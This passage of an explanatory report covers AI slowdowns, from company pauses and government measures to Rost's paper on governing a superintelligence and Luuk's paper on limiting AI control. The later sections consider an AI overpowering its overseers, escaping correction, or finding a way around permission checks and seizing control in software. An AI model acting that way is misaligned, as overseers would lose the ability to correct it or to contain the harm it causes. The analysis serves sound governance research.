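These pauses show that a leading company can stop for weeks and survive. Anthropic delayed its next model within days of raising $81.3 billion on the stock market, when it had strong reasons to appear to be making rapid progress. UA.News reports that the company moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security, and fixed more than 18,000 weaknesses in its systems. But smaller research projects continued, so the company will lose less than six weeks of progress.

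No outside authority ordered any of the pauses, and each company decided when its own would end. Competitors also kept working, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. In the timing test, D is the delay to the whole field, so a company adds almost nothing to D by pausing while its closest rivals continue. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* also said in September that competing incentives could make a wider slowdown unlikely.

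### What governments have done

Only some of the government measures in place by December 2026 bind anyone, and none of them limits how fast AI can improve.

| Measure | Legally binding? | Can officials stop development? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, for models offered in the EU | They can restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Yes | No, but large developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents |
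| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes | No, its duties are similar to California's |
| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | No | No |
| US–China dialogue, announced 25 September 2026 | No | No |

The EU has the strongest powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information about general-purpose models, test them, and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover. It cannot stop a company from training a model in Texas and using it there for research, which is how an intelligence explosion would start. In July the EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028.

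Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House accord, which covers internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee. Courts cannot enforce it. The dialogue with China followed a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping and includes a channel for reporting AI incidents. Before the summit, the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) also advised against ruling the two leaders out. The incident channel is a modest first step, but early arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union also began with a hotline, in 1963, nine years before the first treaty limiting their missiles.

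In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a stronger measure in the US Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would prohibit superintelligence, pause advanced development until federal safety rules exist, and create a new department to oversee AI. According to Common Dreams, Hinton warned that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act. The EU took more than three years to pass its law, so the US bill would have to pass much faster to be in time by Hinton's estimate, and it would bind only the United States.

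### Governing what people cannot understand

Even a well-designed law may fail if its enforcers cannot judge what they are regulating. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Tony Rost (2026) argues that theories of government all assume "cognitive comparability", meaning that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. He tests this assumption on an imaginary superintelligence that people have given authority over a limited task, such as monitoring a treaty. He chooses a favourable case, in which the system at least tries to do its job and people have the legal right to suspend or abolish it.

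| Test | What it asks | Rost's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens judge the reasons for decisions? | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest its power? | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it keep to tasks that lower levels of government cannot do? | Structural failure that better design might fix |
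| Resilience | Can the rest of government cope if it fails? | Structural failure that better design might fix |
| Accountability | Can overseers inspect, question and punish it? | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Depends on technical progress |

A structural failure comes from the gap in ability between people and a superintelligence, so it would remain even if engineers solved today's technical problems. On legitimacy, Rost distinguishes reasoning that is hidden from reasoning that people cannot understand. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a secret formula that predicted whether offenders would commit new crimes. The formula was simple, and its owner could have published it. If people could not follow a superintelligence's reasoning, publishing it would not help.

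The test of non-domination comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree if someone *could* interfere with them at will, however kind that person is. A superintelligence that could overpower its overseers fails this test even if it never does so. Subsidiarity fails because each time the system did better than a human institution, legislators would have a good reason to hand it another task, until little was left for people to decide. Resilience fails because everyone would depend on a single system. Rost thinks that several AI systems checking one another might solve that problem, and that independent reviewers with power to enforce the limits might hold the system to its original task.

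He also finds that safeguards stop backing each other up. A central bank may be secretive, but legislators can still question its governor and refuse to reappoint him. Those checks work because legislators can tell whether inflation is too high. If overseers could no longer judge performance for themselves, they would lose the ability to understand, question and contest decisions all at once.

Critics could object that Rost's tests come from democratic theory, so a ruler whom nobody can understand is bound to fail them. He answers that the tests give mixed results for existing institutions, which a rigged set would not. This answers only part of the objection, because some of the failures follow from his definition of a "radical" gap as one wide enough to stop overseers from judging for themselves. He does not establish how wide the gap would have to be.

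Rost's case reverses the usual one, in which people govern AI. But his reasoning applies whenever overseers depend on those they oversee to explain what is happening. A regulator who needs a company's AI to interpret its own safety tests has authority in name only. His findings therefore support adopting rules that people can enforce without following a model's reasoning, such as limits on chips, while people can still judge the results. They do not establish that control is impossible, because Rost does not class corrigibility among the structural failures, though he says that no one has demonstrated a method that would work on a superintelligence.

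### Limiting control and knowledge instead of intelligence

Most proposals for a slowdown try to limit how intelligent AI becomes. In a November paper, Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that governments should worry more about what AI can do and what it knows. Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer, describes a system's effect on the world as:

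competence = (I × K × C) + (K × C) + C

I is intelligence, K is relevant knowledge and C is control, meaning the actions the system is able and permitted to take. Each runs from 0 to 1. If all three are 1, competence is 3. Halving intelligence lowers it to 2.5, while halving control lowers it to 1.5. With no control, competence is zero. Luuk chose the formula to express his view that control comes first, so it illustrates his argument but does not prove it. He argues from history that dictators of ordinary intelligence have done enormous harm, whereas Archimedes could not have discovered relativity without two thousand years of other people's observations.

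Luuk also simulated agents that search for improvements by testing one idea at a time. More intelligent agents picked better ideas, but each test took all agents the same time. When tests took 100 times longer, as physical experiments might, even an agent that always picked the best idea took about 95 times longer to finish. He then made ten steps of a fast digital search wait for permission. The most intelligent agents in his main comparison had finished 8.6 times sooner than ordinary ones, but the waits cut this advantage to 2.8 times, because agents that waste little time on bad ideas lose proportionally more to a fixed delay. Circuit breakers and Amodei's waiting period rely on the same effect.

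The simulation probably understates what a superintelligence could do, because its agents can only choose ideas from a list. A cleverer system might invent a faster test or a way around the permission. Luuk accepts that his limits are weakest where everything happens in software, such as bank transfers and cloud computing, because a system could gain and use control there before anyone reacted. He therefore wants critical actions to require a physical step, such as two people turning separate keys. He also wants developers to give AI as few permissions as possible and to keep dangerous knowledge out of its training data.

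He rejects limits on intelligence partly because no operator could reduce a running system's intelligence faster than the system improved itself. This is a good argument against waiting until an explosion has begun, but a limit on training applies before the system exists. Limits on what a system may control also face the commercial pressure that weakens containment, since customers pay for agents that act without asking permission. Neither kind of limit is therefore enough on its own. Permissions and physical keys can protect a power grid from the systems of 2026, and a slowdown would give governments time to install them before more capable systems arrive.
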